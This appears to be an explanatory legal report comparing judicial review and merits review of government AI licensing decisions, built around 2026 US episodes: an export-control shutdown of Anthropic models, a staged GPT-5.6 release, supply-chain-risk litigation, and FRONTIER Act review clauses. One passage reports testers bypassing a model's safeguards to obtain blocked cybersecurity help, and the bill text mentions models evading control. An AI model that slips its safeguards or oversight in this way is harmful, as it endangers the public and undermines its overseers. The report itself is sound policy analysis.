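# Independent Merits Review of Government Decisions on AI Model Licensing and Deployment

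## Judicial review, appeal and merits review: what each can change

In merits review, someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the facts, law and policy behind a government decision and can replace it with a new one. In judicial review, which is narrower, a court checks whether the official had the power to decide, acted rationally and followed a fair procedure, but leaves the choice itself to the official. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union can judicially review most government agency decisions. Merits review exists only where a legislature has created it. It is best known in Australia, where one general tribunal reviews federal decisions on matters as different as visas and tax.

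A government that takes on the power to approve AI models has to decide whether developers can challenge its decisions through judicial review, appeal, merits review or some combination of these. An approval decision is a government decision to grant, refuse, attach conditions to, suspend or withdraw permission to develop or release an AI model. Most proposals target frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, though each law sets its own threshold.

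*Certified Safe* (2024), an American proposal, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The proposal would require approval before training and before deployment, and would let the regulator order a recall after release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also consider licences for deployment and potentially for development, but only for the highest-risk activities. A developer might therefore challenge a refusal to let it start a training run or release a finished model, or an order to recall a model that customers already use.

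### The grounds of judicial review

Lawyers usually list the grounds for judicial review in English law under three headings, which Lord Diplock set out in his judgment in a trade union case. In December 1983 the British government barred staff at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, from belonging to national unions, without consulting them. The unions lost in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in November 1984 (the case is cited as 1985, the year of its law report).

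Lord Diplock identified three grounds of judicial review: illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. A decision is illegal if the decision-maker misunderstands the law that governs the power or fails to give effect to it. It is irrational if it defies logic or accepted morality so outrageously that no sensible person who had considered the question could have reached it. Procedural impropriety covers unfair treatment of the person affected and any breach of the statute's procedural rules, even one that causes no injustice. Lord Diplock left room for further grounds, such as proportionality, which several European countries already recognised.

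The bar for irrationality is very high. He explained why by reference to decisions under the royal prerogative, the Crown's non-statutory powers, which generally apply government policy. Court procedure tends to keep the competing policy considerations from the judge, and he thought judges "ill-qualified to perform" the task of weighing them. An AI licensing power would come from a statute, so his remark does not automatically apply, but the same worry about what judges can usefully weigh arises.

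In the same case, Lord Scarman said the government must prove by evidence that national security is at stake. Once it has, the court accepts the government's opinion of what security requires, unless no reasonable minister could have held that opinion. He said he would have found for the unions on the failure to consult if the government had not produced that evidence. On his approach, an AI developer refused on national security grounds could make the government show that its model raises a security concern, but could not have the judge decide how much precaution is enough.

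American law has rough counterparts in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute behind most federal judicial review. Courts set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's authority or otherwise breaks the law, is arbitrary or capricious, or skips a procedure the law requires. The "arbitrary or capricious" ground is the least close match. It requires the agency to have explained itself sensibly on the record, which is much more demanding than Lord Diplock's irrationality test. A court can set aside a decision that many sensible people might have reached because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit its own evidence.

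Judicial review tests whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right, as the Australian legal journal *Hearsay* explains from Justice Brennan's judgment in *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990). Review may lead to a better decision, but only as a by-product of enforcing the law. *Reasons for limiting judicial review*, a discussion paper carried by the Council of Australasian Tribunals, quotes Justice Brennan as saying that if a court happens to avoid administrative injustice or error in this way, "so be it".

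### Merits review, and the appeals in between

Merits review aims to reach the correct or preferable decision. A decision is correct if it accords with the law. Where the law leaves several decisions open, the preferable one is the best of them on the facts. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), guidelines from an Australian government advisory body, describes the reviewer as "stepping into the shoes" of the original decision-maker. AUSPUBLAW's *The allocation of merits review rights in Australia* quotes the High Court of Australia's more technical description of the tribunal's jurisdiction, which is to "re-exercise the functions of original administrative decision-makers".

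Appeals fall between judicial review and merits review. An appeal is a statutory right to take a decision to another body, and the statute, rather than the name, determines its scope. Some appeals cover only questions of law and are hard to tell from judicial review. Others let the appeal body correct factual mistakes that made a difference, and a few are complete rehearings. Australian energy law once had a form called "limited merits review", with restricted grounds. When ministers were reconsidering it in 2016, the Energy Networks Association, an industry body with a stake in the outcome, obtained a legal opinion that judicial review remained "fundamentally different" from it, even allowing for the courts' scope to correct errors of fact. Although the opinion was written for an interested party, its basic point seems right. A statute can give an appeal body more power than a court has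 on judicial review without letting it reconsider the whole decision.

### Five practical differences

The *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024*, as originally made (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), is a convenient example of merits review in legislation. It governs the Australian tribunal, and the Register lists it as in force, in a compilation of 18 May 2026.

Judicial review, merits review and appeal differ in the question the reviewer must answer. In judicial review, a court decides whether the decision fell within the range the law left open, whereas in merits review the tribunal decides what the decision should be. The Act requires the agency to use its best endeavours to help the tribunal reach the correct or preferable decision, so the agency's formal role is to assist rather than to win, though agencies may not always act that way when their own decisions are under challenge.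 On an appeal, the question is usually whether the decision contains an error of a listed type. The tribunal has its own panel that works partly in this way. The tribunal's president can refer a tribunal decision to the panel if it may contain an error of fact or law that materially affected the result.

The evidence each body considers depends on the question it has to decide. A court checking the legality of a decision mostly needs the material the official had at the time, which in the United States means the administrative record, and it admits later evidence sparingly. In the tribunal, the agency must hand over its reasons and every relevant document within 28 days, and each side can bring fresh evidence. The rules of evidence do not bind the tribunal, but it may limit the issues and evidence it considers, so a party with a right to merits review cannot insist on reopening everything.

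Courts and merits review tribunals have both given very little weight to the agency's reading of a statute, at least since the US Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that American judges must reach their own view. On questions of fact and judgement, a court gives the agency a wide margin. The tribunal, however, has all the powers and discretions of the original decision-maker, and those powers do not oblige it to presume that the agency was right. It may well find the agency's experts persuasive, but it treats their views as evidence to weigh against the other side's.

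A developer would probably notice the difference in remedies first. A court that finds a decision unlawful normally quashes it and sends the matter back to the agency, which is called remittal. The agency then decides again and may lawfully reach the same result. The Australian tribunal can affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside and either substitute its own decision or remit the matter. A developer that wins before the tribunal can therefore get its approval without waiting for the agency to decide again.

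Under the Act, a decision stays in force during a review unless the tribunal orders a stay. It may do so where a stay is desirable to make the review effective, after considering the interests of anyone affected. Courts can make similar interim orders. For AI models, the value of a stay depends heavily on the type of decision in dispute. Suspending a recall order returns the model to customers, but suspending a refusal does not in itself give the developer a licence, so the model remains unreleased. The Act also prevents the agency from altering the decision once a review has begun, unless the parties and the tribunal agree or the tribunal sends it back for reconsideration.

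### An invented case

The following example and its figures are hypothetical. A regulator must approve any frontier model before release. Its published policy is to refuse a model if more than 25% of novices can complete a specified hazardous laboratory task with the model's help. In the regulator's test 30% of novices succeed, compared with 18% in the developer's test. The regulator refuses approval, and the developer has several complaints.

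| The developer's complaint | Judicial review court | Merits tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| The statute does not cover this type of model | Decides the point | Decides the point, and a court can correct it on the law |
| The regulator hid its test method until after the refusal | Can quash for unfairness | Gives the developer a proper hearing itself |
| The regulator never looked at the 18% result | Can quash and send back | Looks at the result itself |
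| The regulator's "novices" had laboratory training, so 18% is the better figure | Steps in only if reliance on the 30% was irrational | Decides which figure to believe |
| The limit should be 35% | Asks only whether the regulator could lawfully set and apply 25% | Normally applies the limit, with exceptions |

A court can act on a complaint that the regulator ignored the developer's test. An American judge would probably call the decision arbitrary, and an English judge might say the regulator had left out a relevant consideration. But even if the developer wins, the regulator can read the test, explain why it prefers its own, and refuse the licence again.

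A merits tribunal is most useful in the dispute about the participants. Competent testers could disagree about whether a person with a year of laboratory training is a novice, and Lord Diplock's test leaves such disagreements to the regulator. Courts can review facts to a limited extent. If the regulator's own sheets showed 12 successes out of 50, or 24%, and someone had typed 15, an English court could quash the refusal for a plain and uncontroversial mistake. It would not hold a trial to decide whose test was better. A tribunal could hear both sets of testers, examine how they recruited people, and accept as evidence a third test run after the regulator's decision.

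Because it covers all frontier models, the 25% limit looks like a rule of general application. The Administrative Review Council considers such rules unsuitable for merits review because they resemble legislation and should be subject to the same safeguards. If the regulator had drawn up the limit with one company's model in mind, the Council's reasoning would favour review, since it regards a general-looking power as reviewable when its exercise has a particular effect on individuals. The application of the limit is also open to review. Even where the law makes a result automatic once certain facts exist, the Council would allow review if the facts can be disputed, but only of whether they occurred. So if the law required refusal above 25%, the tribunal would decide only whether the true figure was above 25%. If 25% were only guidance and the regulator could depart from it in a deserving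 case, a tribunal with the regulator's powers could do the same.

Whether a refusal is reviewable might also depend on who makes it. The Council thinks licensing decisions should be reviewable, but it accepts an exception for policy decisions of high political content, including some on national security. It expects the exception to be rare and unlikely to cover a power that does not belong to a minister personally. On this approach, an ordinary regulator's refusal would be reviewable, but the same refusal by a minister on security grounds might not be.

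### Law, fact and acceptable risk

Whether the statute covers the model is a question of law, on which courts have the last word. The share of novices who would succeed with the model's help is a question of fact, even if nobody can measure it exactly, and a merits tribunal can make fresh findings on it. Whether one novice in four is too many is a question of acceptable risk. No test can answer it, because the answer depends on how much danger people should accept in return for the model's benefits. That decision normally belongs to the legislature, or to the minister or regulator it has chosen, and a reviewer can make it only where the law leaves a discretion to exercise.

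The boundaries between the three kinds of review are less clear than the invented case suggests. If each test in that case used 50 people, then 15 succeeded in the regulator's test and 9 in the developer's. With such small samples, a standard 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, is about 19% to 44% for the regulator's test and about 10% to 31% for the developer's. Both ranges include the 25% limit, so a tribunal could accept all of the developer's evidence and still not know whether the model was under it.

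Either the developer or the regulator then has to bear the doubt. Under *Certified Safe*, an applicant must meet each safety requirement to a high degree of confidence, and if that means 95%, the developer fails on its own figures. If the regulator instead had to prove the danger with equal confidence, it would fail on its figures. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much risk is acceptable, although the choice would be written into the statute as a rule of law and argued at the hearing as a question of evidence. The case for letting a reviewer replace an approval decision is stronger when the decision depends more on facts the reviewer can find again. If it depends mostly on how much doubt to tolerate, a reviewer who replaces it is making policy.

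## The US orders on AI models in 2026 and what courts could review

No US statute requires a government licence to release an AI model. In 2026 federal officials nonetheless forced two of the most capable models offline, one of them for nineteen days. They also chose which customers could try a third model before its general release, and barred one developer's products from defence work. They relied on export law in one case, procurement law in another, and elsewhere on requests that companies agreed to follow. The scope of court review depended heavily on which of these they used.

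### From the June order to the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the government may take up to 30 days to examine a model, mainly for cyber capabilities, and that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirement. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the scheme covers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticises this arrangement because companies cannot see the standard and so cannot plan for it. The president gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details.

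Within days Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The government had already had a preview. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then reportedly bypassed the safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence, effective immediately, for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for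 everyone.

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The change came from private negotiation, without any court ruling. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would stay confined to approved US organisations. Mythos 5 therefore remained under something close to a conditional licence, though one based on agreement.

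OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was released in stages during the same weeks. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked for a limited release. SAN (2026), a news outlet, quotes a report in The Guardian that the government was "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Lutnick also pressed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to get other agencies' agreement before even the limited release. Altman complied but told his staff he did not want to work this way in the long term. The government reportedly cleared a wider release on 8 July, though the evidence for that date is weaker than for the others here.

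The administration finished its framework for voluntary review around 1 August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted in September. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exclude open models. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has seen it, and he called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

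Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government claims (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson responded that unclassified status "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

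On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, summarised the government's index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Its summary lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and a draft executive order from May. The government treats the draft order as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government withheld the framework under the exemption for national security secrets, among other grounds, which is somewhat at odds with the spokesperson's remark. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the claimed exemptions.

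Those 28 messages are in effect approval decisions. If the government left a company off a list, the company might never find out, and so could hardly challenge the omission in any forum.

The administration has since moved further towards voluntary commitments. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor and the end of January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. Because the companies hire the auditors, the audits themselves give a developer no government decision to challenge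 in court.

### How a letter became a licence requirement

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the Commerce Department its main power over exports of civilian items with possible military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. A licence requirement can apply only if someone exports an item covered by the regulations, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. BIS normally sets out these requirements in published rules.

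In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that certain transactions will need a licence from then on, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually naming particular customers, and that a public rule often follows. No previously known letter was as broad as this one.

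Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or of diversion to a military-intelligence user, in certain countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. But the firm questions the letter's reach, because it used a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, whatever they wanted the model for.

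It is also unclear whether a model is an "item". The Biden administration put model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule that May. Without it, Commerce needs to treat the model as "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter does not identify what that is.

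The hardest step in Commerce's argument is treating access to a model as an export. Fable 5 users send prompts and receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce treated that exchange as a "release" of the model, and releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export to that person's home country. Yet BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

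Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also draws an argument from the regulations. They exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that a rival laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. But distillation is also laborious extraction from something the user is allowed to see. The essay argues that if the possibility of extraction does not make object code a release, distillation should not make model access one.

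*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out a better argument for the government, which is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they tell an attacker how to build a tool that the regulations already cover. Nobody disputes that the user receives the answer. But this theory would justify a ban on dangerous answers, and Commerce banned the whole model. Rozenshtein thinks that to justify the broader ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. He found the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, which appeared after the text was published, points out that Lutnick had not mentioned individual outputs.

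Fewer officials check an is-informed letter than an ordinary licence application. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to sign off on the letter to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that for such letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process". He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and he would neither confirm nor deny that the call took place. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, for the evaluation.

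### The case for stepping in and the case against the method

Officials presented the letter as a step they took reluctantly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government strengthened its own defences. If Sacks's account is accurate, waiting for a public rule would have left a dangerous tool in general use.

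Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass and used it to expose a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than one hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The factual dispute was over how much the bypass gave an attacker that other models did not. A merits tribunal could have called for the demonstration and had someone run the same prompts on GPT-5.5. Whether any extra danger justified a worldwide shutdown is a separate question, about acceptable risk.

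Some of the sharpest critics of the letter want the government to have this power. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, and that a licensing regime might be necessary. It objects that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and came after customers had begun to rely on the model. It also says that the government's quarrel with Anthropic makes the motive hard to judge. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, added to that difficulty by welcoming the export control as vindication of his earlier break with the company.

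The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a released model, an appeals process, and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm that would go to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them on new evidence. That limit would not have affected Fable 5, which became available again after 19 days. The written finding would matter more for review, because a judge or tribunal could test the government's stated reason.

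Members of both parties questioned Kessler about acting through private letters or about the bureau's preference for enforcement over rules. He expected more rules on model releases, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address what a statute should allow.

### What a court could have examined

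One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Californian company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It asked the judge to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic had more at stake but chose to negotiate instead of joining the case. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped its claims once the government had withdrawn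 the directive. No judge has therefore ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

If Legion had continued, it would have faced section 4821 of title 50, which exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rules on public notice and comment and the entire chapter on judicial review. A court therefore cannot set aside an is-informed letter as arbitrary and capricious. If Commerce had never looked at Anthropic's evidence about GPT-5.5, for example, that omission might be enough to quash the decision in an ordinary case, but it is not a ground for doing so under the export statute.

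The exclusion does not bar constitutional claims or claims that the agency acted beyond its statutory power (ultra vires claims). In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered two ultra vires claims against Commerce under the same Act. FedEx objected to strict liability for carrying goods that turned out to breach export rules, and Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, objected to its place on a trade blacklist. Neither succeeded. An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough for such a claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court further limited ultra vires review to cases where an agency acts wholly outside its powers and against a specific statutory prohibition.

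This would probably have weakened Legion's best argument, that remote access is not an export. The argument is strong as a reading of the regulations, and in an ordinary case after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the meaning of the statute without deferring to Commerce. In an ultra vires case, however, Legion would have needed a clear statutory prohibition. The sanctions statute contains one, the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion's complaint argued that Fable and its outputs qualify. But Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no equivalent.

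The outcome of a free-speech claim would have been harder to predict. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, challenged the rule that he needed a government licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal judge held that code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restriction was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules before it could finish. In Legion's dispute, too, the government changed its position before an appeals court gave a final answer. Courts have not decided whether model weights have similar protection, and SAN reports that many legal experts doubt it.

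A company may also be able to appeal within BIS. Part 756 of the regulations gives anyone directly harmed by a bureau decision a general right of appeal to the Under Secretary. To use it, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule a letter signed by his superior.

The voluntary framework presents a different obstacle to judicial review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process and has legal consequences. A request to hold back a release may not qualify, even if the developer complies. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignore the June order's process. A developer could cite that remark to argue that the request was really a command. It would still have to show that a specific decision bound it, and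 it would risk receiving an is-informed letter while pursuing the case.

### The supply-chain-risk cases

Section 4821 does not extend to procurement law, under which two courts closely examined a security decision about Anthropic. The dispute began in late 2025, when the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The company had to challenge one designation in the federal district court in San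 Francisco and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit.

The San Francisco case depended on section 3252 of title 10, which Congress wrote in 2010 to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin decided the case on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how closely a judge can examine a security decision when ordinary review is available. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Its author warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has it, that such a model does not change by itself, and that the department and its cloud suppliers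 test each new version before use.

By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it did not trust the company, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin compared that argument with officials' behavior. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models, which implied that they were essential. The day after the designation, the memorandum's author emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing before acting, exceeded the statute and acted arbitrarily. She did not decide whether the military should use Claude, and the department remained free to choose another supplier.

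Lin rejected one claim, that the actions were ultra vires and breached the separation of powers. The exclusion in export law would not bar constitutional claims like those that succeeded, on speech and due process, but it would bar the arbitrariness claim, which relied most directly on the weakness of the memorandum.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the parallel exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the result largely to the court's reading of the word "manipulate". The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive.

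| Point in dispute | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | None once the department has the model | Enough, through training and possible updates |
| Earlier refusals of government tasks | Anthropic fixed them, with no sign of malice | They support the finding of risk |
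| Steps the department skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless, since they would not have changed the decision |
| Retaliation for speech | Proved | Rejected |

The wording of the two statutes cannot explain the whole table, because neither the retaliation claim nor the effect of a missing hearing depends on the definition of a supply chain risk. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in San Francisco. The majority also deferred much more to the department on the facts. Katsas asked whether the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might restrict Claude, and found "ample support" that it did. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about tampering after delivery, and that the majority accepted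 as sufficient what Anthropic could in theory do through training and updates. A merits tribunal would have had to decide for itself how likely Anthropic was to do it.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, and had excused the department from the statute's notice and response procedure (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two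 days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

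## Review clauses in AI laws and bills

A statute written for frontier models could settle much of what the lawsuits of 2026 left open, including who hears a developer's challenge and whether the model stays offline during the challenge. Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes, and the European Union and China already have laws in force. None of the main review clauses lets an independent body decide afresh whether a developer may release a model. The closest power is the EU courts' ability to reset a fine.

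### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill would not require developers to get permission to release a model (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Instead, Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

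The word "imminent" narrows this less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. That definition describes when the risk exists and leaves open when the harm would come. On a literal reading, a model that is risky today qualifies even if the catastrophe is years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, and after *Loper Bright* it would not have to defer to Commerce's reading.

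The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment, and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both by explaining in writing why the risk leaves no time. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must then issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must also apply them and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

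A developer can ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary may designate an officer to conduct the hearing, but the Secretary makes the determination. Section 8 does not bar an officer who took part in the original order. The developer is entitled to any technical assessment and to all the information the Secretary relied on, with no express exception for classified material. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence supports the order".

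The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor during an investigation, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. If courts adopted that definition, the Secretary could win with evidence that made the danger plausible but less likely than not. One credible test might be enough, even if the developer's own test contradicted it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the burden as "justifying the order", which sounds like a heavier burden than the one in the bill's text.

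Even so, the hearing partly resembles merits review, because the Secretary can set aside, limit or suspend the order if the evidence is weak, without the developer having to prove a legal error. The developer can also apply for rescission, which the Secretary must grant once the risk has gone or the developer has met the criteria stated in the order. A test of an improved safeguard would be most useful at that stage. But in both cases the Secretary is reconsidering their own order, and the bill contains no express right to go to court if the Secretary refuses to rescind it.

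### Court review under section 8

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction, and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The judge may disturb the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise not in accordance with law. The burden therefore shifts from the Secretary, who has to support the order at the hearing, to the developer, who has to show in court what is wrong with it.

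The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A developer that ignores a final order cannot argue in a later penalty case that the order was invalid. Penalties can reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison. This is still more review than export law allows, because a judge could quash a final order if the Secretary had ignored the developer's evidence.

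No court may review or suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. Paragraph (k)(7) makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the structure or authority of the Secretary under the Act, violates the Constitution. That wording suits a challenge to the statute better than a challenge to a single order. In Anthropic's procurement case, Judge Lin's findings of retaliation and denial of a hearing concerned what particular officials had done to one company. A developer with the same complaint about a provisional order might have to wait for the final order before going to court.

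The final order might never come. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, and if the Secretary had imposed it through a provisional order and then let that order lapse, no court could have reviewed it on ordinary grounds. A judge might still hear a constitutional claim, because the Supreme Court expects very clear wording before it reads a statute as barring such claims altogether. But the statute does appear to bar a claim that the evidence was poor.

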